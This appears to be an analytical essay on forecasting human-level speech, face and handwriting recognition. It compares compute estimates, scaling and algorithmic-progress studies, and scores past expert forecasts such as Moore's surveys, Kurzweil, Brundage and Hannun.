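Whisper used about 42 times as much training compute as the projected speech network would need for one pass. On that same processor, its training would take more than ten years. But Whisper was trained on many languages and kinds of recording, while the projection was for one company's English collection. Deep Speech 2, which narrowly beat its makers' human baseline on clean audiobooks in 2015, is a closer match. Its training took roughly $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, about a quarter of the projected pass. There is no such estimate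 for Microsoft's 2016 program, the subject of the best-known claim of human parity, so its training compute can't be compared with the projection.

The amount of compute also doesn't determine accuracy. The large version of wav2vec 2.0 took nearly as much compute as Whisper, but the wav2vec 2.0 program specialised for audiobooks made more than twice as many errors across a wide set of English tests. Someone forecasting from compute alone would have expected them to perform about equally well.

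There is little compute data for face recognition. Epoch AI lists DeepFace and VGG-Face, another early face network, without compute figures. It gives $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations for training a 2015 network from the University of Maryland and Rutgers University, about one nine-thousandth of the figure for Whisper. The list doesn't give the 2015 network's task, but it was probably face recognition.

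Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the general-purpose models that did well on historical handwriting, took about 300 million times as much compute to train as the digit committee. But the same training also taught it to write, translate and program, and nobody has worked out how much of the compute was needed for handwriting.

### What they take to run

Moravec's estimate should be compared with the computing power needed to run a program, which is much lower than that needed to train it. During training, a network processes a recording in a forward pass, then makes a backward pass to adjust its connections. Hestness and colleagues put the backward pass at about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, and transcribing speech requires only the forward pass.

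The projected network would therefore do about 190 billion operations for each recording. The transcripts average roughly 80 characters, or about eight seconds of speech, so keeping up with a speaker would take about 23 billion operations a second. That is 23,000 MIPS if one arithmetic operation counts as one instruction, or about one four-thousandth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

A similar calculation gives an upper limit on the computing power needed to run Whisper. Dividing its training compute by the 680,000 hours of recordings it was trained on gives 1.7 trillion operations for each second of sound. Running it should take at most a third of that, or about 570,000 MIPS, and less if training went through the recordings more than once. On that basis, Whisper used less than 1% of the speed Moravec thought a brain-like machine would need, and came within a percentage point of professional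 transcribers.

This shows that 100 million MIPS was the wrong threshold for forecasting transcription, since anyone who used it would have predicted human-level programs too late. But it doesn't refute Moravec, because people use only part of their brains to understand speech, and he never said how large a part.

His figure is closer to the computing power used for training, though he didn't intend it for that purpose. A computer with 100 million MIPS would take about 16 months to do the arithmetic in Whisper's training.

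Almost as soon as face recognition matched people on news photographs, it could run on little computing power. Taigman and colleagues reported that DeepFace took about a third of a second per photograph on one core of an ordinary processor. The general-purpose models that read historical handwriting in 2024 needed far larger computers, but customers share those machines, and a page cost a cent or less.

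## How do hardware growth and better software turn into a date?

Moravec's estimate for the brain and Hestness and colleagues' projection for a speech network are both amounts of computing. To turn either amount into a date, a forecaster needs to know how much computing developers use today and how fast that is growing.

It can grow in three ways. Chips become cheaper for the same performance, developers spend more, and better software gets the same result from less arithmetic. OpenAI notes that gains from hardware and software multiply. Suppose a dollar buys twice as much arithmetic, a developer spends three times as many dollars, and a new method needs half the arithmetic. The new training run is then worth 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 of the old ones. Counted in doublings, the gains simply add up, so the time to reach a target is

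$$t = \frac{\log_2 R}{h + b + s}$$

years. Here *R* is how many times more computing the target needs, and *h*, *b* and *s* are the doublings per year from cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better software. Software "doubles" when the same result takes half the arithmetic. Anything that doubles every two years contributes 0.5.

The 2019 speech projection required 33 times as much data and a network with 6.6 times as many parameters. The amount of arithmetic in training is proportional to the product of the two, so *R* is about 218, or 7.8 doublings. With the corrected figures of about 19.5 times the data and 5 times the parameters, *R* is about 97, or 6.6 doublings. The dates in the table use the published projection and count from the start of 2019.

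| Assumed growth | Doublings a year | Years for 218 times | Date | Years for 97 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware alone, doubling every two years | 0.5 | 15.5 | 2034 | 13.2 |
| The same hardware, software half as fast | 0.75 | 10.4 | 2029 | 8.8 |
| The same hardware, software equally fast | 1.0 | 7.8 | 2026 | 6.6 |
| The same hardware, software doubling every 16 months | 1.25 | 6.2 | 2025 | 5.3 |
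| Training compute growing fivefold a year | 2.32 | 3.3 | 2022 | 2.8 |
| Fivefold a year, plus software doubling every 16 months | 3.07 | 2.5 | 2021 | 2.1 |

The date depends far more on the growth rate than on the amount of computing needed. Correcting the projection cuts the computing needed by more than half but shortens each wait by only 15%, whereas changing the growth rate moves the date from 2034 to 2021.

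### Which assumption came closest?

The projection that assumed fivefold growth in training compute came closest to the actual date. By 2022 Whisper had exceeded all the projected inputs. It used 37 times as much English speech as Baidu's collection, had about twice as many parameters as the projected network, and took 42 times the arithmetic of one projected pass. Enough computing was available even sooner, since wav2vec 2.0 used nearly as much in 2020.

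This checks the inputs but not the error rate. The target was a character error rate (CER) of 4% on Baidu's own recordings, and we can't work out from other tests when a program would have reached it. Whisper almost certainly had a CER below 4% on clean audiobooks, because its word error rate (WER), which is usually higher than CER, was 2.7%. Its WER across a wide set of English tests was 12.8%, so its CER there may still have been above 4%. A date of 2025 is therefore possible for harder recordings, but 2034 looks much too late.

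The fivefold rate also relies on hindsight, because it describes language models since 2020. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) gives a rate of about tenfold a year for the leading systems of 2012 to 2019, which would have put the speech target in 2021. The record for speech programs is limited, but their training compute grew about 4.4-fold a year between the DistBelief network of 2012 and Deep Speech 2 in 2015, which gives a wait of just over three and a half years.

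### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

The two-year doubling comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The amount of arithmetic a dollar buys has often grown more slowly. Epoch AI found that it doubled every 2.3 years for graphics processors doing 16-bit arithmetic, and every 2.95 years for the top processors. At those rates, hardware alone would take 18 or 23 years to reach the speech target.

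More recent progress has been faster but uneven. According to Epoch AI, the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Nearly all of that gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Before then the growth rate was 6% a year, and at that rate it would take more than 90 years to reach the speech target. A forecaster who extrapolated from hardware progress in the spring of 2024 would have made much the same mistake as Fortner did with the flat stretch in speech recognition.

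Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts that growth at fivefold a year for frontier language models. If chips improve by 49% a year, the rest must come from spending about 3.4 times as much each year, on more chips or longer training. In doublings, bigger budgets account for about three-quarters of the total. Company accounts roughly agree, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. (That spending presumably also covers running models for customers.)

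A speech developer doesn't have to be at this frontier. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the language model Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, more than 100,000 times as many as Whisper took. When a target needs far less computation than the largest existing run, its date depends mostly on when somebody decides to pay for it, which is hard to predict from a smooth growth rate.

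### How fast does software improve?

Grace found in 2013 that gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. She estimated software's contribution mostly by subtracting the progress that faster computers could explain from the total. In chess and Go, for example, hardware seemed to account for about half the improvement. She warned that people tend to write about the problems where progress has been fastest, which biases such figures upwards.

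For speech and faces, her survey has only curves of falling error, which don't separate the effects of hardware and software. Her ratio comes from chess, Go and physics simulations, and applying it to speech gives dates of 2026 to 2029, which seem too late. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the ratio "with low confidence" and notes that the evidence stops in 2013, just after deep learning took off.

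Running old software on new computers, and new software on old ones, separates the two contributions more cleanly. The closest thing to such a test for any of the four recognition tasks is an experiment on handwritten digits described in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy added modern training techniques to a digit-reading network from 1989 and cut its error rate by more than half, with no extra data or computing. However, a miniature version of a newer design, the vision transformer, did badly with the same amount of computing, so some modern methods help only on modern hardware.

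The best-known measurement of software progress comes from image labelling. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI trained a series of newer networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and compared how much arithmetic each needed. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. The reduction came partly from fewer passes through the images and partly from less arithmetic in each pass. Moore's law would have made the same training 11 times cheaper over those years.

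Progress was faster in translation, where a newer design matched a three-year-old system with 61 times less training compute, so the compute needed halved about every six months. OpenAI cautioned that it had only a few measurements on a few tasks, and thought similar rates were more likely on similar tasks with similar investment. Face recognition fits those conditions better than speech does, but OpenAI measured neither.

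The 16-month figure is also difficult to use for forecasting human parity, because Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute it took to repeat something a network had already done, while a forecast of parity is about doing something for the first time. OpenAI acknowledges that the breakthrough behind a new capability may reduce the compute it needs from an impossible amount to a merely large one, and that a trend starting from AlexNet leaves out such a step.

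The estimated contribution of software also depends on the accuracy level chosen as the target. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more computing, so newer software seems to have contributed little. The old network might never reach a hard target, and then newer software seems to account for nearly all the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the choice of target could change the estimated rate of software progress about tenfold.

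"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" instead fits one model to the published results of 124 image classifiers. The model predicts accuracy from a network's training compute, the number of training images and the year. If later networks are more accurate than earlier ones with the same compute and data, the model attributes the difference to better algorithms. The paper estimates that the computing needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. If hardware performance also doubles every two years, the speech target is 4.2 years away, with an interval of 2.2 to 7.9 years.

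Software's share of progress depended on the two networks compared. It was about 71% between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a network from 2017, but 25% between ResNeXt-101 and a later network, BiT-L, which relied more on computing and data. A single ratio like Grace's doesn't show this variation.

Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that better software gave language models a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5 times a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds the rate up to three. At three times a year, a model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. Whitfill argued in 2025 that the 22,000 figure may be about ten times too high, because the models with the best software also tended to have the most computing power. That would cut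 the rate to about two times a year.

### Will the computing become unaffordable?

Thompson and colleagues argue, partly on theoretical grounds, that budgets can't keep growing as they have. Neural networks usually have more parameters than training examples, so developers have to enlarge the network as they add data. Training arithmetic is proportional to parameters times examples, so doubling the data quadruples the arithmetic. In statistical theory, error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data and 16 times the arithmetic.

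The researchers went through 1,058 papers and found that computing needs appeared to rise faster in practice than in theory. On ImageNet, the computing needed rose with about the ninth power of performance (95% confidence interval 7 to 13.9). With an exponent of nine, halving the error takes 512 times the computing. Much of this growth came from running more machines for longer, which costs proportionally more. AlexNet needed two graphics processors for less than a week in 2012, while the leading network of 2019 needed about 1,000 specialised chips for six days.

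Thompson and colleagues projected that cutting the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times as much computing and cost about $100 billion. An exponent of nine would give a factor of only about 1,800. The published figure matches an exponent of about 14, which they got from a rougher measure based on the hardware each team had used. Another curve that fitted the data about equally well put the cost at $10 billion billion. These figures support the claim that the old way of improving was becoming expensive, but their range is too wide to predict when progress that way would stop. Thompson and colleagues expected developers to find much more efficient methods or stop making progress, rather than spend such sums.

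The team also looked for data on Switchboard, but too few speech papers reported how much computing they had used. The learning curves from Baidu suggest a smaller exponent for speech. Error falls with the 0.291 power of the data, and the network's parameters grow with the 0.54 power, so computing grows with the 1.54 power of the data. The computing needed then rises with the power

$$\frac{1.54}{0.291} \approx 5.3$$

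of the improvement in error. Halving the error takes 5.3 doublings, or about 39 times the computing. With hardware alone that means a wait of more than ten years. With fivefold growth in training compute it takes a little over two.

One reply to Thompson and colleagues is that better software will relieve the pressure on budgets. Erdil and Besiroglu, who extended the same team's ImageNet data, concluded that algorithms had mattered about as much as computing. The two groups nearly agree about the rate. When Thompson and colleagues added a time trend, they found that three years of better algorithms had the same effect as ten times the computing, or doubling it about every 11 months. They doubted that this helps at the frontier, because better algorithms might mainly reduce the computing needed for old results, and finding them might itself take more computing. The efficiency studies don't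 settle whether they are right.

Budgets have also grown much more than one would expect from the argument. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so the industry as a whole could now afford $100 billion, though that would still be an extremely large amount to spend on labelling photographs.

Falling prices are only a partial answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. It also found that much of the progress on advanced tests had come from using more expensive models, as Thompson and colleagues would have predicted.

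Their argument was never very strong for speech recognition, because even the projected network needed only about three months per pass on one processor. Cost is a more serious limit for general-purpose models, including those that now read old handwriting.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula accounts only for limits on computing, but for speech, data was the more likely bottleneck. Training collections grew from Lamel's 140 hours in 2000 to Deep Speech 2's 11,940 hours in 2015, doubling about every 28 months. At that pace, collecting 33 times as much data would have taken almost 12 years. A careful forecaster in 2019 would have calculated one date for computing and another for data, and used the later one. That forecast would have been about eight years late, because Whisper's internet recordings supplied that much data at once.

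The next improvement would be harder to supply in this way. On Baidu's curve, going from a CER of 4% to 1% takes a further 117-fold increase in data, to about 27 million hours, which is more than five times what Whisper large-v3 used. Each pass through the data would take about $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly one seven-thousandth of the Grok 4 run. So a speech developer on this curve would run out of recordings long before affordable computing. Better software may not help much with the shortage, since Erdil and Besiroglu found that newer algorithms saved computing but had no clear effect on how much data a network needed.

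The assumption that compute budgets will keep growing at the same rate is likely to fail next. Developers have increased training compute partly by training for longer, and Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which extending them further will not be worthwhile. If runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute falls to about 3.6-fold, and a target like the 2019 one takes 4.2 years to reach instead of 3.3.

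The supply of chips sets another limit. The leading laboratories have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole, which they can't do indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, reaching the same target would take almost six years.

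Slower budget growth would probably slow software progress too. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in language models. They removed modern improvements from a small network one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed. Most of the improvements had cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two.

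The large gains appeared only with scale. The researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that many language and speech programs used before transformers. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They estimate that the switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing network size against data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured in doublings. That estimate relies on a long extrapolation, because the networks they trained had at most 29 million parameters.

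If Gundlach and colleagues are right, *s* in the formula isn't fixed, and a laboratory whose computing budget stays small gets only a fraction of the software gains measured at the frontier. The finding may also apply to speech, because in a 2021 study they cite, transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs at modelling speech sounds. Baidu's projected network was built on LSTMs, so its learning curve may overstate the computing a transformer would need for the same error rate.

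Forecasters can also count the same gain twice. The growth in training compute already includes cheaper chips, so adding half a doubling a year for hardware wrongly shortens the speech forecast from 3.3 years to 2.8. Multiplying separately measured software gains similarly overstates progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that such gains multiplied to a 21.7-fold improvement, but a network with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient.

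The way chips store numbers can lead to a less obvious kind of double counting. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that special number formats and circuits added to the gains in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. A chip can do more operations per second if each number takes up fewer bits, but developers need training methods that tolerate the lower precision. A forecaster who counts the extra speed as hardware progress and the new training method as software progress counts one improvement twice. Epoch AI's 49% figure avoids this by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits, so halving the precision to double the speed leaves the score unchanged.

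## How accurate were the published forecasts?

Speech researchers surveyed in 1997 typically expected programs to match the average human transcriber by 2020. When Roger Moore repeated the survey in 2009, the typical answer was 2035. Microsoft's program reached that level on Switchboard in 2016. Most of the published forecasts, including these two, were based on people's judgement rather than calculated from error rates, training data or computing power.

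### The 1993 dispute over small improvements

At a US National Academy of Sciences colloquium in early 1993, the speech researcher Levinson asked two speakers how the best laboratory programs compared with people. In his account, Levinson's *Speech Recognition Technology*, he lists three claims that both speakers and many of the participants supported:

- The best programs made only about ten times as many errors as people.
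- Programs that eventually matched people would closely resemble the existing ones.
- The technology was already commercially viable.

The tenfold figure agrees with the results Lippmann collected four years later. The claim about resemblance is partly right. Microsoft's 2016 program still used a search to combine separate acoustic and language models, although both relied heavily on neural networks. Whisper, released in 2022, is a single network that converts sound directly to text.

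Levinson thought small improvements were unlikely to produce machines that could handle ordinary conversation in ordinary surroundings. He compared transcription research to Ptolemaic astronomy. By adding circles to circles, Ptolemy's followers predicted the positions of the planets better than the first crude elliptical orbits did, but they could not explain the forces involved. Levinson wanted researchers to work on meaning first, and expected the words to "fall out" once a program had understood the message.

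He himself forecast that progress would seem painfully slow, but that human-level recognition would be everywhere in 40 to 50 years, or between about 2033 and 2043. He thought this would take a scientific revolution.

Levinson's forecast now looks too late for transcription, and he was wrong about how machines would get there. Programs matched professional transcribers on Switchboard 23 years later, and their developers were still working on transcription, not meaning. Levinson could fairly reply that deep learning was a revolution. But one of the papers he was criticising had already discussed neural networks, so the method that succeeded was not the missing science he had in mind. His forecast was mainly about spoken conversation with machines, and the date he gave for that hasn't arrived.

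Some participants said that people were hardly better than programs at a standard test involving spoken questions about air travel. Levinson doubted it, and added that researchers had tailored the test to what programs could already do. He was right on this point, which later caused trouble.

### Five rounds of the same question

Moore's surveys are the best record of what specialists expected. Every six years he gave attendees at a speech recognition workshop a list of statements, and they wrote the year they expected each to come true, or "never". One statement was that accuracy would equal "that of the average (individual) human transcriber". *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) gives the results of all five rounds.

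| Survey | Respondents | Median year | Years ahead | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 23 | 9% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 27 | 19% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 26 | 19% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 15 | 4% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 0% |

The expected date slipped by 15 years in the first 12 years of the survey. The dates for the other statements slipped too. Across the twelve statements that Moore used every time, the median year went from 2010 to 2020 and then to 2028.

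If the Switchboard result of 2016 counts as matching people, the 1997 answer was four years too late, the 2009 answer 19 years too late, and the 2015 answer 14 years too late, even though the event was only about a year away by then. So the forecasts got worse between 1997 and 2009, even as the researchers learned more. The researchers seem to have extrapolated from recent progress, as one does when fitting a curve. Progress on telephone speech was slow in the 2000s, and curves fitted to the Switchboard results available in 2010 gave dates of about 2022 or 2037.

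However, the 2021 respondents evidently didn't think it had happened, because their median forecast was still nine years away. If they were right, the 1997 answer was ten years too early instead of four years too late. The statement specifies an average individual, not a committee or the best of three, which favours Microsoft's baseline. But it doesn't specify which recordings to test the transcriber and the program on. On CallHome in 2017, IBM's program still made more errors than the least accurate of the company's three transcribers.

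The medians also hide wide disagreement. In an earlier *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (2016), Moore and Marxer report that answers to this statement in 1997 ranged from that year to 3001, and they suspect that some people were joking. Many respondents picked round numbers, with a peak at 2050 in each of the first four rounds. In 2009, respondents' optimism did not correlate with their years in the field.

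The participants agreed not to publish the 1997 results because they were so pessimistic that they might discourage funding agencies. The results appeared only in 2005, together with those from 2003. Anyone looking for expert opinion before then would have missed the most pessimistic evidence, which was also the most accurate about transcription, judging by Switchboard.

Specialists were particularly bad at predicting the end of their own methods. From 2003, Moore asked them when most programs would completely abandon hidden Markov models, the statistical method that tracked how one speech sound follows another. In 2003, 41% said never. In 2009, 29% still said never, and the median answer was 2033. That year, 35% also said programs would never give up language models based on counting short runs of words. Deep networks began replacing parts of the old design around 2010. By 2021 nobody answered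 "never" for either method, and the median answers were 2025 for hidden Markov models and 2030 for the language models.

### Forecasts of use came true late

The 1997 group was much too optimistic about products. They expected most new personal computers to come with dictation by 2000, most automated telephone lines to accept speech by 2002, and voice recognition to be common in homes by 2007. The 2021 respondents dated these three developments to 2020, 2021 and 2022 respectively. Measured against those dates, the forecasts were 15 to 20 years too early.

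At least one forecast would have been wrong even if speech recognition had been perfect. In 1997 the median forecast was that most flights would be booked by talking to a machine on the telephone by 2007. By 2015 the median had moved to 2032, and 41% of respondents said it would never happen. Respondents explained that people found websites easier to use for booking flights.

The same problem affects the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who reasoned largely from the growth of computing power. Moore added six statements from Kurzweil's 1990 and 1999 books to the survey.

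| Kurzweil's prediction | His date | Survey median, 2003 | Survey median, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People create most text by continuous speech recognition | 2009 | 2100 | 2050 |
| Most routine business is between a person and a virtual personality | 2009 | 2043 | 2070 |
| Answering machines talk to callers and judge how urgent the call is | 2000s | 2015 | 2030 |
| Telephones translate between speakers of different languages | 2000s | 2030 | 2034 |
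| Most interaction with computers is by gesture and spoken conversation | 2019 | 2053 | 2050 |
| Pocket-sized listening machines for people with hearing loss are common | 2019 | 2020 | 2026 |

The 2021 respondents put all six in the future, after every one of Kurzweil's dates had passed. For dictated text the verdict is hardly in doubt. Moore, Li and Liao (2016), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, surveyed the general public and found that most users still preferred typing to talking, and that accuracy, privacy and online accessibility were the main obstacles. (The public was nevertheless more optimistic than the experts.)

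The forecasts for the translating telephone are harder to judge. If Skype Translator, which appeared in 2014, counts, Kurzweil's date was about five years too early and the date given by the researchers of 2003 was 16 years too late. If the telephone has to translate as well as a competent interpreter, it may not exist yet. Kurzweil's statement, as Moore worded it, only requires that the telephones "allow" two people to speak.

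Levinson and Hannun both repeat the saying that technology forecasts are too optimistic in the short run and too pessimistic in the long run. Hannun explains this with a chart on which a straight line starts above an exponential curve and later falls below it. This explanation works only if forecasters also overestimate the current rate of progress, because a line that follows the actual rate never rises above the curve and would be too pessimistic from the start.

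The 1997 survey fits the saying, but the difference between its near and distant forecasts may be due more to their subjects than to how far ahead their dates were. The statements with near dates were mostly about what people would buy and use, while those with distant dates included what programs would be able to do. For example, the median date for a ten-minute telephone chat with a machine that the caller takes for a person was 2050 in each of the first three rounds, then 2035, then 2030.

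### The plateau claims of 2012

Ernest Davis thought that software for vision and language usually levelled off well below human ability, a view he based on watching several fields rather than fitting a curve. In an email that Grace reproduces, he wrote that a trivial method usually gets surprisingly far, some easy improvements follow, researchers gain a little more by adding huge amounts of data and statistics, and progress then becomes very slow. His main example was extracting facts from news stories. A student's program from 1979 was about 40% accurate on a few topics, and the best programs some 35 years later were about 65% accurate, though he stressed that the two figures weren't comparable.

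Davis gave no date and allowed for "important exceptions", so this wasn't quite a forecast. But many exceptions soon appeared in recognition. Programs had beaten untrained people at matching frontal portraits by 2007, and they roughly matched the human estimate on handwritten digits in 2012. They beat people on Labeled Faces in the Wild and on isolated Chinese characters in 2015, and matched them on Switchboard in 2016.

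Davis knew that startling improvements sometimes happened, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's recent success in image recognition as an example. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, said in 2013 that Hinton's team had achieved an error rate of 15% where everybody else had 25%, mostly by running a well-known method fast enough on graphics processors to train it on a large dataset. This matters for Davis's argument because he had treated adding more data and tuning as the stage when progress runs out.

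Moore's claim, also from 2012, is easier to test. Grace reports that he thought progress in transcribing conversational speech was slowing towards a minimum error rate of 20% to 50%. IBM's program had a word error rate (WER) of 8.0% on Switchboard by 2015 and, in 2017, 10.3% on the harder CallHome recordings. The lower end of Moore's range was already doubtful when he gave it, since a Cambridge program had reached 19.3% on Switchboard in 2000. Like Fortner two years before, he mistook a decade of slow progress for a limit. His forecast was wrong on both standard telephone tests, though he may have had harder recordings in mind, such as meetings.

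### Optimists in the deep learning years

In December 2014 the journalist Jack Clark repeated a remark that speech recognition was where image recognition had been in 2011, the year before Hinton's success. In *Speech Recognition Is About To Get Frighteningly Good*, Clark expected devices that would work well in very noisy places, and quoted a startup founder who predicted commercial products with human accuracy or better. The direction was right, and Microsoft claimed parity with humans within two years. But the forecast gave no date or error rate, so it would have been hard to prove wrong. The analogy was also slightly out of date, because srconstantin dates the sudden improvement in speech recognition to 2011.

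Miles Brundage, who studied progress in AI, made a riskier forecast in early 2017, giving a 60% chance that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" by the end of the year. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) explains that he meant programs would beat the average person, and compete with teams of people, on most recognised tests, say seven out of ten suggested by experts.

He scored the forecast false, citing noise, accents and several people talking at once. But he didn't carry out his own test or ask experts for the ten tests. He relied on a blog post arguing that the problem was unsolved and on the fact that no leading laboratory had claimed success. I suspect few would dispute the verdict, but he judged a broader question than the one he had set.

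One miss at 60% doesn't show bad judgement either. Brundage made five forecasts at that level of confidence that he could score, and three came true, matching his stated confidence. His Brier score for all his forecasts that year was 0.22. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The speech forecast alone scored 0.36.

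He attributed the miss to relying too much on one expert's enthusiasm and not knowing the field well. His forecasts of the mean and median scores across dozens of Atari video games, which he made by extending the lines on a graph by eye, all came true. His separate forecast that programs would clearly beat people at one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, did not. The AI researcher Marc Bellemare told him that programs had reached the forecast range for the mean and median scores only because developers used far more computing power than before.

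Brundage also said that speech programs were still trained on about 20,000 hours of transcribed recordings, and that a few hundred thousand might be needed to find out whether more data would solve the problem. He based this estimate on Baidu's learning curves, and it was better than his headline forecast. Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours, came within a percentage point of professional transcribers on a small set of recordings in 2022.

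### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) lists 32 tasks from the first round. One is to "transcribe human speech with a variety of accents in a noisy environment", and the standard is "as well as a typical human can". None of the 32 involves matching faces or reading handwriting or print, and Moore's statements are all about speech, so neither series can be scored on those tasks.

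The task's wording is closer to everyday listening than Switchboard is, but it is vague. In 2024, Whisper large-v3 matched or beat British listeners in noise, which meets the noise requirement for one set of sentences. Whether a program meets the accent requirement also depends on which listeners it is compared with, because typical people in Glasgow and Lagos find different accents difficult. The wording doesn't specify whether the program has to match each of them on the accents they know best.

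AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used almost the same questions as the earlier rounds, so changes in the answers should mostly reflect changes of opinion. The broadest forecast, the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, has moved closer with each round. It was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the round published in September 2026. In Moore's first three rounds, the forecasts moved further away.

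These dates are fragile, however. In the latest round, asking when machines could take over every occupation gave 2098, 56 years later, and the researchers don't fully understand why. Only about 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, and the results were published 21 months later. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to find respondents.

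*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Moore's surveys suggest that specialists can also be too pessimistic, since most of his specialist respondents expected accurate transcription later than it came.

### Hannun's predictions for 2030

Hannun made nine predictions in 2021 and admitted that the more controversial ones were partly a wish list. With four years left before the deadline, only some of the nine are specific enough to check.

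| Prediction for 2030 | What would settle it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised and pretrained models are here to stay | Share of new programs that use them | On course |
| Most speech recognition happens on or near the user's device | Share of audio processed there | Open |
| Training on the device is much more common | No starting level given | Too vague to score |
| Sparsity is a key research direction | No measure given | Too vague to score |
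| Lower WER on common benchmarks fizzles out as a research goal | Whether papers still pursue it | Partly true |
| Programs pass on richer output than a transcript | What leading programs return | Not true of Whisper |
| Personalised models are commonplace | Share of users who have one | Open, with some evidence against |
| Programs do 99% of transcription | Share of minutes transcribed | Open, but costs favour it |
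| Voice assistants improve only incrementally | No threshold given | Probably too cautious |

The prediction about training methods looks strongest. Hannun expected programs to keep learning from recordings without human transcripts, either by self-supervised learning, as wav2vec 2.0 does, or from transcripts written by another program, as Whisper large-v3 mostly did.

Hannun expected recognition to move onto people's devices because recordings would stay private, replies would come faster, and the program would work without an internet connection. The difficulty is that small networks are less accurate. The version of Whisper that matched British listeners in noise is about 20 times as large as the base version, which did worse than the listeners. Hannun hoped that sparsity, which means setting most of a network's connections to zero, would close this gap. He expected little further gain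 from storing each number in fewer bits, since going from eight bits to one makes a network at most eight times smaller.

His prediction about benchmarks was half right. As he expected, the leading programs' scores on LibriSpeech are now too close together to rank them. But researchers still report word error rates on it. Chen and colleagues did so in 2025, although they were studying the effects of scale and not just claiming a record.

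Hannun wanted programs to return a network of possible wordings, each with a weight, so that a voice assistant could detect where the transcription was uncertain. Whisper returns ordinary text, and it tends to replace unclear speech with a fluent but wrong phrase. That error shows why his idea would be useful, but it isn't evidence that developers have adopted it.

He cited two results in favour of personalisation. Giving a program the user's contact list raised the share of names it recognised from 2.4% to 73.5%, and adapting programs to individual speakers with speech disorders cut their word error rate by 64%. He argued that programs had nearly reached the lowest possible error rate on short clips without context, so further gains had to come from using information about the user. Whisper's gains came instead from training one general model on a much wider range of speech. Personalised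 programs could still become common for people whose speech the general model handles badly.

The 99% forecast is the only one with a number, but Hannun doesn't say what it is a percentage of. If every automatically captioned video counts, programs may have passed 99% already. If only paid transcription counts, the answer depends on how many customers still want a human. By 2022 a program could match good human services on Switchboard at a small fraction of their price, which gives customers a clear financial reason to use one.

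His cautious forecast about voice assistants has probably proved the least accurate. He thought speech recognition no longer held them back, and that understanding language would remain unsolved in 2030. Language models have since improved faster at answering questions than he seems to have expected. Still, his phrase "incrementally, not fundamentally" is loose enough that he could defend it.

### Which methods did best?

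The scorecard covers forecasts made before 2018. For the surveys, it uses Switchboard and Microsoft's routine transcribers as the test, which is the choice most favourable to machines.

| Forecast | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Levinson, 1993: human-level recognition everywhere by about 2033–2043 | Judgement | Too late for transcription, open for conversation |
| Kurzweil: most text dictated by 2009 | Mainly computing growth | False |
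| Speech researchers, 1997: average transcriber matched by 2020 | Survey | 4 years too late |
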